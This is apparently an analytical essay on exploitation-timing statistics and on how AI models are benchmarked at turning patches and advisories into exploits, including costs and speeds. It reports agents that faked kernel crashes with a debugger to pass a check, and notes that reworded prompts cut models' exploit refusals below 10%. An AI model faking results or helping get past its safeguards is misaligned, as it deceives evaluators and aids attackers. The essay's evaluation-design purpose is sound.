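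The mean of minus 7 days averages long negative gaps with positive ones, so few flaws may be near it. Even people at Mandiant have presented it as typical. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, takes it to mean that vulnerabilities are "often exploited a week before a patch even exists". It is fair to say "often" before a patch, but only about flaws that attackers exploit at all. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, out of GTIG's total of 127 exploited flaws for that year.

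A measure based on the first attack also leaves out attacks on a zero-day after it is patched. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the July 2025 patches, and three more did afterwards. Mandiant's method records a single negative number for this flaw, although most of the groups known to have exploited it could have used the patch to develop their attacks.

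### One-days on their own

The best baseline for a model that works from patches is the time attackers take to exploit one-days alone. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of the 41 one-days in Mandiant's 2023 data within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The median was therefore between a week and a month. Only two took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years.

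This small sample dates from before models could do such work well, so it suits a comparison of attackers with and without AI. It has two biases that pull in opposite directions. The true delays were probably shorter, because victims often fail to notice or report the first attack and Mandiant had to estimate some of the dates. But the sample includes only flaws that somebody attacked, and leaves out the much larger number that nobody did, some of which may have been too difficult to be worth the trouble. If a model exploits one of those in an afternoon, it may have made possible an attack that would never have happened otherwise, and an average delay would not capture that change.

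The delay before attackers use a disclosed flaw varies greatly with how hard it is to exploit. Mandiant compared a flaw in a WordPress payments plugin with one in Fortinet's remote-access software. Attackers used the plugin flaw soon after an exploit was available, and it was simple enough for them to automate large campaigns. The Fortinet flaw drew immediate attention and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it because its targets had several layers of protection. Across the 2023 data, Mandiant found no consistent relation between the date of a public exploit and the date of the first attack. Of the flaws with a public proof of concept or exploit, 72% had no known exploitation.

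This supports Grossman's view better than most of the evidence he offers, since it suggests that a published exploit often changes nothing. However, Mandiant attributed the difference to how complex a flaw is to exploit and how valuable it is to the attacker, and AI could make complex flaws easier to exploit. If it does, the delay should shrink most for flaws like the Fortinet one, where an exploit took real work to develop, and hardly at all for flaws that were always easy. None of the published averages separates these two groups.

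### Why VulnCheck's median fell

VulnCheck lists many more flaws than Mandiant and measures the delay from publication of the CVE record instead of from the patch. It groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared, however old they were. A flaw from 2019 that attackers first exploited in 2026 therefore enters the 2026 figures with a delay of about seven years.

The median fell by a third, from 120 days to 80, and it is tempting to conclude that attackers now work a third faster. The underlying counts, taken from the half-year report and from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), suggest something else:

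| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, at 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in the first half of 2026. Among flaws first exploited within a year of publication, the share exploited in the first month fell from 60% to 55%. The median dropped mostly because fewer very old flaws joined the list, which has little to do with how fast attackers react to a new disclosure.

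One row does fit the idea that attackers are getting quicker at using fixes. In six months, VulnCheck recorded 75 vulnerabilities first exploited between 1 and 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. That is nearly twice the rate, in the period when a one-day exploit would be most useful. But the share first exploited on or before the day of publication fell at the same time, so some of the increase may come from small shifts in dates.

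Such shifts are easy to produce, because a CVE's publication date only roughly matches when attackers learn of a flaw. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity explains that vendors sometimes published an advisory first, attackers then exploited the flaw, and the CVE record came last. VulnCheck counts such a flaw as exploited on or before the day its CVE record was published, even though attackers already had a public advisory. VulnCheck itself published the CVE records for 81 of the 884 flaws. Tran and colleagues found that fixes in open-source projects are often visible weeks before the CVE record, so the measured delay is shorter than the time attackers had.

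The date of the first known attack on a flaw depends on who is watching for attacks. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 draw on 79 organisations that were each first to report an exploited flaw. One of them, CrowdSec, joined in 2025 and ranked second among these sources by 2026. A new source that watches for attacks on recent flaws could lower the median time to attack even if attackers got no faster. A third of the flaws on the 2026 list are in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins, so the figures are also less informative about operating systems or browsers than the size of the list suggests.

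Researchers could measure the time from disclosure to the first public exploit instead of waiting for attacks, but this measure has become less reliable as AI has spread. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. Hundreds of non-functional proofs of concept followed the release of fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Researchers who counted these without testing them would record an exploit for each flaw almost immediately.

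News reports have also misstated these figures. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) calls the 120 and 80 days an "average", although both are medians. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, writes that half of all flaws are now first confirmed as exploited within 80 days, but VulnCheck's figure covers only flaws that were exploited. VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published flaws implies that about 35,000 CVEs were published in those six months, so Joos's version would imply roughly 17,000 exploited flaws instead of 495.

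### Why recent flaws look fast

According to Rapid7, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The means are much higher because a few flaws were listed very late. A listing can also follow the first attack by days or months, and some exploited flaws are never listed. Of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy systems in early 2026, only 12 were in the catalogue.

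Rapid7 reports an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation for the third quarter of 2026. This figure is the closest to what people fear from AI, but it covers only 43 flaws, which Rapid7 selected for severity. In 34 of them, an attacker needed neither a password nor any action by a user, and attackers were always likely to exploit such flaws first. The 71% figure may have a different base, because no whole number of flaws out of 43 rounds to 71%. Rapid7 describes it as a share of "tracked exploitation", which could mean attacks instead of flaws.

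Any figure for newly disclosed flaws also leaves out attacks that have not happened yet. If at the end of September an analyst checks flaws disclosed since July, the longest possible delay is about 90 days, or two weeks for a flaw disclosed in mid-September. The slow cases are missing, so the average delay comes out lower than it would for the same flaws two years later. VulnCheck avoids this by counting old flaws, but they can then move the median, as they did in 2026. A fair comparison would follow the flaws disclosed in each period for the same length of time, say 31 days.

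In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. (The earlier figures appear to be for half-years too, since VulnCheck's count for the whole of 2025 is well over 300.) On this measure, early exploitation was flat while the number of published flaws grew quickly. This is the strongest evidence against a general acceleration in that period, although some of the evidence for its last weeks, in June, would not yet have come in.

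### More exploited flaws in 2026

GTIG's September 2026 analysis covers two more months and suggests the opposite. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), GTIG recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Exploited flaws it rated high-risk rose from 28 to 75. Over the same eight months, the number of CVEs published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 to 10,740.

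GTIG suggests that most of the growth in exploitation came from one-days, and simple subtraction supports this. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives monthly averages for both years:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| One-days (by subtraction) | 2.5 | 7 |

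One-days account for about 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws a month. GTIG rounded the zero-day averages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller, but the monthly number of exploited one-days at least roughly doubled. Zero-days also grew, mostly late in the period. August had 22, about a quarter of the eight-month total.

GTIG's figures may differ from VulnCheck's flat ones because the two groups count different flaws. VulnCheck lists more than four times as many exploited flaws a month as GTIG, so a change among a few dozen serious ones could be too small to notice in its total. GTIG's increase is also in the number of exploited one-days, which does not necessarily mean that attackers exploited each one sooner.

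GTIG offers AI as one explanation, saying "it is possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to use language models to study patches, advisories and proofs of concept. It has since found a server on which an attacker's AI agents did this without a human operator. But the totals do not show who or what wrote each exploit, and several other explanations fit them.

The simplest explanation for the rise is that attackers had more flaws to choose from. If vendors patch twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same small share of them, the number of exploited one-days doubles even if every exploit is written by hand. AI tools found some of the additional flaws, so AI may still have contributed indirectly, but through discovery and not faster exploitation. GTIG may also have detected more of the attacks that took place. Its one-day figures imply only about 50 or 60 flaws in eight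 months, so one busy group or one new set of sensors could noticeably change the count.

The timing is also inconclusive. Mandiant's mean fell from 63 days to 5 between 2018 and 2023, before language models could do this work reliably, so a further fall in 2026 could continue a trend that had other causes. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Of the threat reports Rapid7 followed in its third quarter of 2026, 8% described AI as an operational part of an attack. An exploit written with AI may look like any other to investigators once it reaches the victim, so that share is better evidence that known AI use was limited than that actual use was. GTIG's figures are what we would expect if AI had begun to help attackers exploit one-days, but they would look much the same if it had mainly helped researchers find flaws.

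### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

By the end of August, GTIG had observed attacks exploiting 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws was 1.4% for the first half of the year, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Rapid7 puts the share at 0.8% for 2025. It counted 146 exploited flaws, which implies about 18,000 disclosures, so it was probably counting only the more severe flaws in both numbers.

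GTIG's and VulnCheck's figures differ partly because VulnCheck records many more attacks, and partly because it divides all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, by the CVEs published in the same period. Its ratio can therefore fall because publication speeds up. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous six months while published CVEs rose by 45%, so the ratio fell even though defenders faced more newly exploited flaws. Garrity notes that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so it is too early to know whether it will catch up with the rise in publication.

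He also looked at 1,061 flaws that AI tools had helped to find and confirmed that 14 of them, or 1.3%, had been exploited, about the same rate as for flaws in general. This rate doesn't measure whether attackers use AI to exploit flaws that people discovered, though some news reports took it as reassurance about AI-driven attacks as a whole. CyberScoop also points out that the main AI discovery programmes started only in April and May, so attackers had little time to exploit their findings before the half-year ended.

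### How quickly owners patch

The most widely quoted patching figures for 2026 come from Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* adds that only 26% of flaws in CISA's catalogue were fully fixed, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon's report also found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, more than by any other method.

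These figures cover only flaws in CISA's catalogue, which Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) describes as "must-patch". Owners have been told that attackers are using these flaws, which gives them more reason to hurry, so flaws outside the catalogue probably go unpatched for longer. Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, also supplied data on exploitation and patching for the report. Organisations that track their flaws with such products may well patch faster than those that don't track them.

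The 26% counts only full fixes, so it does not mean that three quarters of vulnerable systems stay open. An organisation that patches 990 of its 1,000 affected computers has removed nearly all of the exposure without fully fixing the flaw. But the remaining ten may be forgotten machines that an attacker can reach from the internet, so a high patching rate can also make an organisation look safer than it is.

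Analysts can calculate the median time to patch from completed fixes alone, or they can include unfinished ones and find when half of all cases were closed. Suppose 100 organisations have a flaw and 26 of them eventually fix it completely. If the median among those 26 is 43 days, only about 13 of the 100 had finished by day 43. A median of 43 days across all 100 would mean that 50 had finished by then, which is impossible if only 26 ever do. So if both Verizon figures describe the same cases, the median must leave out the unfinished ones, which makes patching look faster than it is.

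The rise from 32 days to 43 came in a year when organisations had many more catalogued flaws to deal with, so they may have handled each one as efficiently as before and still fallen behind. Either way, the rise supports premise 5, which only requires that owners fail to speed up. CISA now recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days, and Windows Autopatch shows that a well-managed group of office computers can come reasonably close. Servers and network equipment are harder to patch quickly because an update can interrupt a service people depend on.

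By these figures, attackers were already ahead of defenders before AI could have made much difference. In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers exploited more than half of the one-days within a month of the patch, while the median time to fix a catalogued flaw was 32 days in Verizon's previous report and is now 43. The two sets of flaws only partly overlap, and a first attack somewhere in the world does not mean that every unpatched organisation is under attack that day. Still, GTIG saw one group exploit a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software within four days of its disclosure in 2026, and five more groups do so within seven.

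## What a reproduction test should give the model

An attacker who starts work on the day a fix appears has less information than one who starts a week later, when the advisory, the CVE record and perhaps someone else's exploit are online. The inputs a test designer gives the model determine which of these moments the test represents. If the model receives a description and the old source code, its score estimates what an attacker could do with those two things. That score may greatly overestimate what an attacker could do with only a compiled update, and underestimate what one could do with a finished exploit.

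Let *S*(*I*) be the reproduction score when the model receives the inputs *I*. Researchers can measure the value of one more input, *x*, by running the same flaws with and without it:

value of *x* = *S*(*I* + *x*) − *S*(*I*).

A real attacker may have to obtain *x* first. If they manage this with probability *p*, their expected success rate is about:

*p* × *S*(*I* + *x*) + (1 − *p*) × *S*(*I*).

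A tester who supplies *x* assumes that *p* is 1. This assumption is reasonable for a public advisory, but much less so for a working copy of an obscure industrial controller. The formula is approximate, because flaws for which *x* is hard to get may also be harder to exploit.

### Rumours and advisories

AI agents can sometimes work from just a rumour of a vulnerability. Schneier's post includes the open-source developer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents worked from a rough hint. He concluded in August 2026 that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, thinks the agents' speed looks incompatible with embargoes, the periods in which maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix.

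A single success can't show how often such hints lead nowhere. According to a reader's comment under the post, Madhavapeddy helps maintain a programming-language compiler, so he is probably better than most attackers at directing agents and judging their results. Researchers could test the idea properly with little extra work by adding a CyberGym level that gives only the name of the affected component. It would fit between the existing level with no description and the one with a short description.

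Attackers get the full description when the advisory comes out, and researchers have tested this input more than any other. The best-known result is still from 2024, when Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 exploited 87% of flaws with the description and 7% without it, given five attempts at each. Single attempts with the description succeeded only 40% of the time.

CVE-Bench shows a smaller gap. Zhu and colleagues ran three kinds of agent on GPT-4o, with up to five attempts at each of the 40 web applications. In their results section, agents exploited up to 25% of the applications in the one-day setting and up to 13% in the zero-day setting. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best one-day result, so readers may find either number quoted.)

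The scoring rule probably explains part of the difference. Fang and colleagues checked by hand whether the agent had exploited the intended flaw, while CVE-Bench accepts any attack that reaches one of its eight goals. Over five attempts, one agent, AutoGPT, scored higher without the descriptions than with them because it found easier flaws than those in the CVE records. In a payroll application, it logged in as administrator through a weakness in the login form that was unrelated to the listed flaw. That result would be just as useful to a criminal, but it isn't evidence that the agent could reproduce a disclosed flaw.

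These comparisons and the one on CyberGym all use old models. GLM-5.3's 85.3% on CyberGym shows how much better models have become at working from a description and source code, but we would have to see its score with the code alone to tell whether models still need the description.

### The fix and what comes with it

Attackers can read an open-source fix as soon as a developer commits it in public, often weeks before the CVE record appears. This early access matters especially for Linux, because a fix in the main kernel still has to reach the versions people run, such as Ubuntu and Android. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch-to-PoC* that this often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year. During that time, attackers can study a fix that many users can't yet install.

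Pu and colleagues tested what a model can do at that moment. They used 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers to demonstrate Linux kernel exploits, so researchers had already exploited every flaw. The agent received the commit that fixed the flaw, the kernel's source code and a running copy of the kernel from just before the fix, but no internet access. It passed if it crashed the kernel, so the score measures how often it produced a proof of concept, not a working exploit.

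With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent succeeded on 56 flaws in the first run, and successes took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average. It succeeded on 52 in a second run, and further attempts at the remaining flaws raised the combined total to 64. Pu and colleagues checked the first run's crashes by hand. Across the two models they tested, they also found four cases in which the agent had used a debugger to fake a crash or tamper with the kernel, and they counted these as failures.

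A commit contains more than changed code. It also has a message in which the developer explains the change, and some messages give away a great deal. Pu and colleagues sorted the messages by how much they revealed, then repeated the test with the messages removed:

| Content of the commit message | Flaws | Reproduced with the message | Reproduced without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No admission that a flaw exists | 13 | 6 | 6 |
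| Admits a flaw but gives no steps to trigger it | 79 | 44 | 29 |
| Gives steps to trigger the flaw | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 56 | 39 |

The drop from 56 to 39 is too large to attribute to chance, since the agent reproduced 23 flaws only with the message and six only without it. An assessor worried about a phone maker that ships changed code without explanation should therefore use the lower figure. Messages can also be misleading. The agent failed on one flaw in every setting because the message and the changed code both pointed to one kind of object in the kernel's memory, while the damage happened in another kind.

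Some fixes come with a regression test, a program that checks whether the flaw has returned. The test may have to trigger the flaw, so it can amount to a nearly finished proof of concept. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. Their system, CVE-Genie, uses several cooperating agents to collect the public information about a CVE number, rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and write a program that checks it. When they withheld the advisory for a flaw in a text-processing library, CVE-Genie worked out the exploit from the developers' regression test in nine minutes, for $0.67. With only the CVE description, it needed two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50.

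A real attacker can read the regression test that comes with a fix, so it is realistic to let the model read it too. But the model then has much less to work out, and its score is a poor guide to how it would do on fixes without a regression test, which were the majority in Tran and colleagues' sample. Testers should report results separately for fixes with and without regression tests.

Ullah and colleagues also withheld whole inputs from CVE-Genie on 15 flaws that it had reproduced in three consecutive rounds with full information. It reproduced 11 without the advisory, 10 without the fix and 9 with only the description. The score could only go down because they chose flaws that the system could already reproduce. With only 15 flaws, each one also changes the score by nearly seven percentage points. The experiment suggests that each input helps, but it can't show which one helps more.

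For closed-source software, a realistic test gives the model two compiled versions of the program, one from before the update and one from after. Codex built more exploits in the CyberBinGym experiment when it had both. Few attackers have the source code, so a test that provided it would measure what an insider or someone who had stolen the code could do.

### Public exploits and the internet

An attacker can copy or adapt a published exploit. Few flaws get public exploit code within a year, but exploits for the most attractive ones may appear within days. A test that allows internet access therefore measures both how well a model can reuse an existing exploit and how well it can write one, and the balance depends on how well known the chosen flaws are.

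The main problem with Fang and colleagues' result is that their agent may have found exploits that other people had posted. It could search the web, and all 15 flaws were already public. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, raised this objection in 2024. Fang and colleagues point out that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, but an exploit may be on a different page from the advisory. They also withheld the agent's prompt from the public version of the paper for ethical reasons, which made the result harder for outsiders to check.

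A second run of the same test without web search would have answered Rohlf. A score still near 87% would have meant that the model was writing exploits itself, and a far lower one that the agent was mostly a convenient way to find and run other people's code. Such an agent could still help an unskilled attacker, but Metasploit has offered much the same service since 2003. The agent would also do little to relieve the shortage of exploits on which the case for a new danger depends.

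CVE-Genie's large test covers flaws with and without a proof of concept in the advisory, but its results conflict on which group had the higher success rate. In a breakdown of 25 leading flaw types, it succeeded on 56% of flaws with a proof of concept (178 of 319) and 43% of those without one (117 of 271). The totals for all 841 flaws imply the reverse, with success rates of roughly 46% with a proof of concept and 56% without one. About 49% of the flaws had no proof of concept, but they made up 54% of the 428 successes. The breakdown may count some flaws twice, because a flaw can belong to more than one type. Neither comparison is controlled, and the flaws that people write proofs of concept for may differ from the rest.

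Cutting off the internet makes the test harder than a real attack, because attackers can look things up. CVE-Genie couldn't build the discussion software Discourse to reproduce any of its flaws, because the installation guide was on an external site that a real attacker could have opened but the agents couldn't. Testers could let the agent download software and documentation that existed on the day of disclosure, block anything newer, and check the logs for signs that it had found an existing exploit.

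### A working copy of the target

Most reproduction tests give the model a vulnerable program that is already running. Preparing one takes people a long time. Zhu and colleagues spent five to 24 hours on each CVE-Bench flaw, including the time to reproduce the exploit. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts took over 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 flaws, or about ten hours each.

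For a model that must do this work itself, the chance of success is a product:

*P*(success) = *P*(working copy) × *P*(exploit, given a working copy).

In an early trial on 60 flaws, CVE-Genie set up 32 of the programs correctly and exploited 16 of those. It scored 27% for the whole job, but would have scored 50% if the tester had supplied the 32 working copies. Even the 50% may slightly overstate the model's ability to exploit flaws, since programs that are easy to install may also be easier to exploit.

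Web applications are especially awkward because they often need a database, a server and several other services before they run at all. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, screened 20 agents on three web flaws and tested the best three on 80, each with three different language models. They scored the stages separately and gave the agent correct answers for the earlier ones, so that a failure at one stage would not spoil the next:

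| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the vulnerable application | 20.0% | 38.8% |
| Name the file that contains the flaw, in three guesses | 37.5% | 58.8% |
| Trigger the flaw, given its exact location | 8.8% | 21.3% |
| Do everything from the source code and description, in three attempts | 10.0% | 22.5% |

The best agent completed the whole task for 63% of prototype pollution flaws, which affect JavaScript libraries that are simple to install. It completed none of the SQL injection flaws, which need a working database, and set up only 8% of the applications. Liu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to complex environments, and this contrast supports that explanation. But setup can't explain all the failures, because even when agents were given the flaw's location and correct answers from the earlier stages, none triggered more than about a fifth of the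 flaws.

Logging in was another obstacle. In a separate experiment by Liu and colleagues on 12 SQL injection flaws, the best combination of agent and model triggered 67% of them when the researchers supplied a login token (the code that proves a user has logged in), 50% when the agent had to log in by itself, and 8% when it got no help with logging in. The researchers had also banned the agents from using a web browser, which made logging in harder than it would be for a person. How easily an attacker can log in depends on the product. Anyone can open an account on a public forum, but an attacker may have to steal a password to reach a company's payroll system. A test of such flaws should state what access it assumes the attacker has.

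A low score on setup is only of limited reassurance, because an attacker has to install a product only once to study all its flaws, and can get help from a person or copy someone else's installation. Some attackers skip setup and try their exploits directly on victims, at a greater risk of being noticed. The setup results also come from models released by mid-2025, and newer models may well do better.

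A prepared target can also make the task unrealistically easy. Pu and colleagues' kernel had many features switched on and a built-in tool that reported memory errors immediately. Attackers can build such a kernel to study a flaw, but the machines they want to attack may have the vulnerable feature switched off, so a crash on the test kernel is weaker evidence that any particular machine is vulnerable.

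Extra tools made less difference than extra information. When Pu and colleagues took away the debugger, the stronger model's score fell by one point. When they removed specialised command-line programs, its score fell by ten points and the weaker model's rose by three, but neither change was statistically significant. With the commit messages, the stronger model scored 17 points higher and the weaker one 11 points higher. Testers who want to describe an attacker accurately should focus more on which documents the model is given than on which tools it can run.

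### Finding the fix among ordinary changes

Every test described so far that supplies a fix also identifies it as a security fix. An attacker watching a public repository has to pick out the security fixes from among new features, tidying and ordinary repairs. The messages on 13 of the 100 kernel fixes did not mention any flaw that someone could trigger.

Pu and colleagues' agent still reproduced six of those 13 flaws, or 46%, compared with 56% for messages that admitted a flaw without giving steps. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a discreet message offers little protection once somebody knows where to look. If discretion helps, it is mainly by hiding the fix among other changes, and the test doesn't require the agent to find the fix.

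The cost of that step depends on how well an attacker can filter out ordinary changes. Suppose a project makes 1,000 changes, ten of which fix exploitable flaws. Failed runs of Pu and colleagues' agent cost an average of $5.96 each. If an attacker ran it on every change, and ordinary changes cost as much as failed runs, the attacker would spend about $5,940 for between five and six proofs of concept, or roughly $1,060 each. When the researchers pointed the agent to the fixes, each proof of concept cost about $7.

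Now suppose that a quick first pass picks out nine of the ten fixes and wrongly flags 5% of the other changes. The attacker runs the agent on about 59 changes, spends around $330 and gets about five proofs of concept, at $66 each plus the cost of the first pass. The numbers of changes and the filter's accuracy are invented, but the example shows that supplying the fix can make an attack look many times cheaper than it would be. The missing step may still not be much of a barrier, since even $1,060 is a small sum for a criminal group.

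Some people and systems can already do this filtering, as the nginx and Dirty Frag cases show, but two successes don't show how many fixes went unnoticed or how many false alarms there were. A test could measure both by mixing security fixes with ordinary changes from the same weeks, then reporting the share of fixes the model finds and the number of harmless changes it flags.

### Flaws the model has seen before

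Language models are trained on public text and code, which may include the advisory, the fix and an exploit for an old flaw. A model trained on these can pass the test by recalling them. Researchers call this contamination, and it can raise the score even when the model has no internet access during the test.

The usual check compares a model's success on flaws from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The models Pu and colleagues tested had a cutoff of 30 September 2024. The stronger one reproduced 34 of 58 flaws fixed before that date (59%) and 22 of 42 fixed after it (52%). Pu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and concluded that success is not sensitive to the cutoff.

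Their sample is too small to support so firm a conclusion. By a rough calculation, a six-point difference between groups of this size has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The data are compatible with no contamination, but also with memory having raised the score for older flaws by 25 points. The data do show that the agent can reproduce a flaw without remembering it, since it reproduced about half of the newer ones.

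Fang and colleagues' agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after GPT-4's cutoff, so memory probably doesn't explain most of its success. This result doesn't answer Rohlf's objection, because a web search can find pages newer than the training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 80 flaws became public before their models' cutoffs, so their scores may be too high.

To check whether a model could have seen a flaw in training, a test should use the date of the fix rather than the date of the CVE record, because open-source fixes usually come first. Ullah and colleagues chose CVEs published from June 2024 onwards, after the May 2024 cutoff of the two models they used, and concluded that the models had not seen them before. But some of the fixes could have been in the training data. Pu and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting flaws by the date of the fix.

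CyberGym becomes more exposed to contamination each year. All its flaws were public by 2025, so a model trained later may have seen the fixes, the descriptions and discussion of the test itself. Memory could account for some of the rise in scores since 2025, although nobody can tell how much from the scores alone. Testing on new flaws avoids this problem, but there are fewer of them, so the scores are less precise. With 42 flaws and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

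Another possible check is to compare a model's scores with and without the CVE number. The number contains no technical information, so if adding it raises the score of a model without internet access, the model is probably recalling something it has seen. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Cisco-led study, defines six levels of information that allow this comparison. The first has only the text of the CVE description, the second adds the number, and higher levels add official data about the flaw, security advisories and related material from GitHub. These levels would be useful in other tests, but in the study a language model graded the exploits against a list of criteria and nobody ran them, so the study's own scores are weak evidence that the code works.

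Refusals can also make scores too low. In their early trials with simple prompts, OpenAI's o3 refused about 40% of requests for exploits and GPT-5 refused more than 82%. Newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, refused fewer than 10% after small changes to the wording. A test that counts refusals as failures may therefore partly measure the developer's safeguards, which some attackers will get around.

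A model that has memorized an old exploit can still help an attacker, because many systems stay unpatched for years. But memory can't help with a flaw that became public yesterday, and a fast model would add most to the danger in the days after disclosure. Scores for old and new flaws should stay separate because they measure different things.

### Choosing the inputs

The most direct test of the threat from newly disclosed flaws uses flaws fixed after the model's training cutoff and gives the model what is public on the day of disclosure. A second run without the ready-made target shows how much of the job still needs a skilled person. The other conditions below are worth adding when an assessor has a particular attacker in mind.

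| What the model receives | Attacker and moment | Question the score can answer | Main risk of misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current code, with no hint | Anyone, before disclosure | Can the model find unknown flaws? | The full list of flaws is unknown, so a low score may miss real finds |
| Code and a vague hint | Somebody who hears a rumour during an embargo | How much does careless talk give away? | The tester may write a hint that is too helpful |
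| A stream of changes, most of them harmless | Somebody who watches a public repository before any announcement | Can the model notice and use a quiet fix? | A high share of fixes found may hide many false alarms |
| One security fix and the source code, with no message or regression test | Somebody who has already identified the fix | How much does the changed code reveal by itself? | The score leaves out the work of finding the fix |
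| Old and new compiled programs, with no description | Somebody who studies a closed-source update on release day | How much protection does compilation give? | The model may know the source code if the program is really open source |
| Advisory, fix, source code and a running target, with no public exploit | A skilled attacker on the day of disclosure | Can the model turn a new disclosure into an exploit? | The attacker may not have a running target |
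| The same, plus a public exploit or open internet access | An attacker days or weeks later | Can the model adapt other people's work? | Copying may look like skill |
| A CVE number and internet access, with no target | An unskilled attacker at any time after disclosure | Can the model do the whole job alone? | Failures at setup may hide an ability to write exploits |

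## How to score speed, cost and reliability

Suppose two models each build exploits for half of the flaws in a test. One needs 40 minutes and $30 per exploit, the other three weeks and $50,000. Their reproduction scores are identical, but few criminals would pay for the second model, and by the time it finished, many owners would have installed the fix. A pass rate also hides whether a success was a lucky run and whether the model got any further than a crash. An assessor therefore needs five more measures:

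| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to first success | Time from the start of work on a flaw until the model first triggers or exploits it |
| Success within a limit | Share of all tested flaws on which the model succeeds within a stated time and budget |
| Cost per success | Total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of different flaws on which the model succeeds |
| Repeatability | Share of repeated trials on the same flaw that succeed |
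| Conversion | Share of triggered flaws for which the model also builds a working exploit |

### Anthropic's Firefox and Windows tests

Xiao and colleagues' study from June 2026 has results on all five measures, though not for both of its targets. In the Firefox test, the models received the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and one build of the JavaScript engine from before the fix and one from after. They did not have the developers' regression test, the advisory, or internet access.

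The test had two stages. In the first, each of six models had three trials per flaw to produce a crash, with a budget of three million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per trial. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11, and the older Opus 4.5 triggered two. In the second stage, the models received a proof of concept from the first and had three more trials to turn it into a working exploit. Mythos Preview built eight exploits, Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none.

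In the Windows test, the models had Microsoft's advisory and a live virtual machine to attack, as well as the old and new compiled programs. The 21 flaws dated from January and February 2026. Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200. Opus 4.8 crashed it with 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each. Only Mythos Preview gained full control of the machine, which it did with eight of the flaws.

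An assessor who counted only crashes would have concluded that Opus 4.8 was nearly as dangerous as Mythos Preview.

### Measuring time

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash after about 12 minutes. It had triggered 13 flaws within 40 minutes, and the fourteenth took roughly three hours. Thirteen runs of at least 12 minutes each can't fit into 40 minutes one after another, so these times are for an attacker who works on every flaw at once. The same must be true of the roughly 12 hours it took to produce eight exploits.

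For each flaw, Xiao and colleagues report the fastest of the three trials, and for exploits they add the fastest crash time to the fastest exploit time. If the three trials took one, four and ten hours, the published time would be one hour, although the average is five. An attacker can match the one-hour result by paying for three simultaneous runs and stopping when the first succeeds, but the published times are too short for somebody who runs the model once. The figure of just under an hour for the first exploit is even more selective, because it is the best result across all 18 flaws.

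The measured time also excludes preparation. In the Windows test, reconstructing readable code from the compiled programs and comparing the two versions took about two hours for all the files together. Mythos Preview's first Windows crash took 31 minutes, so an attacker starting from scratch might have needed two and a half hours. The same two hours would add proportionally little to an exploit that takes most of a day.

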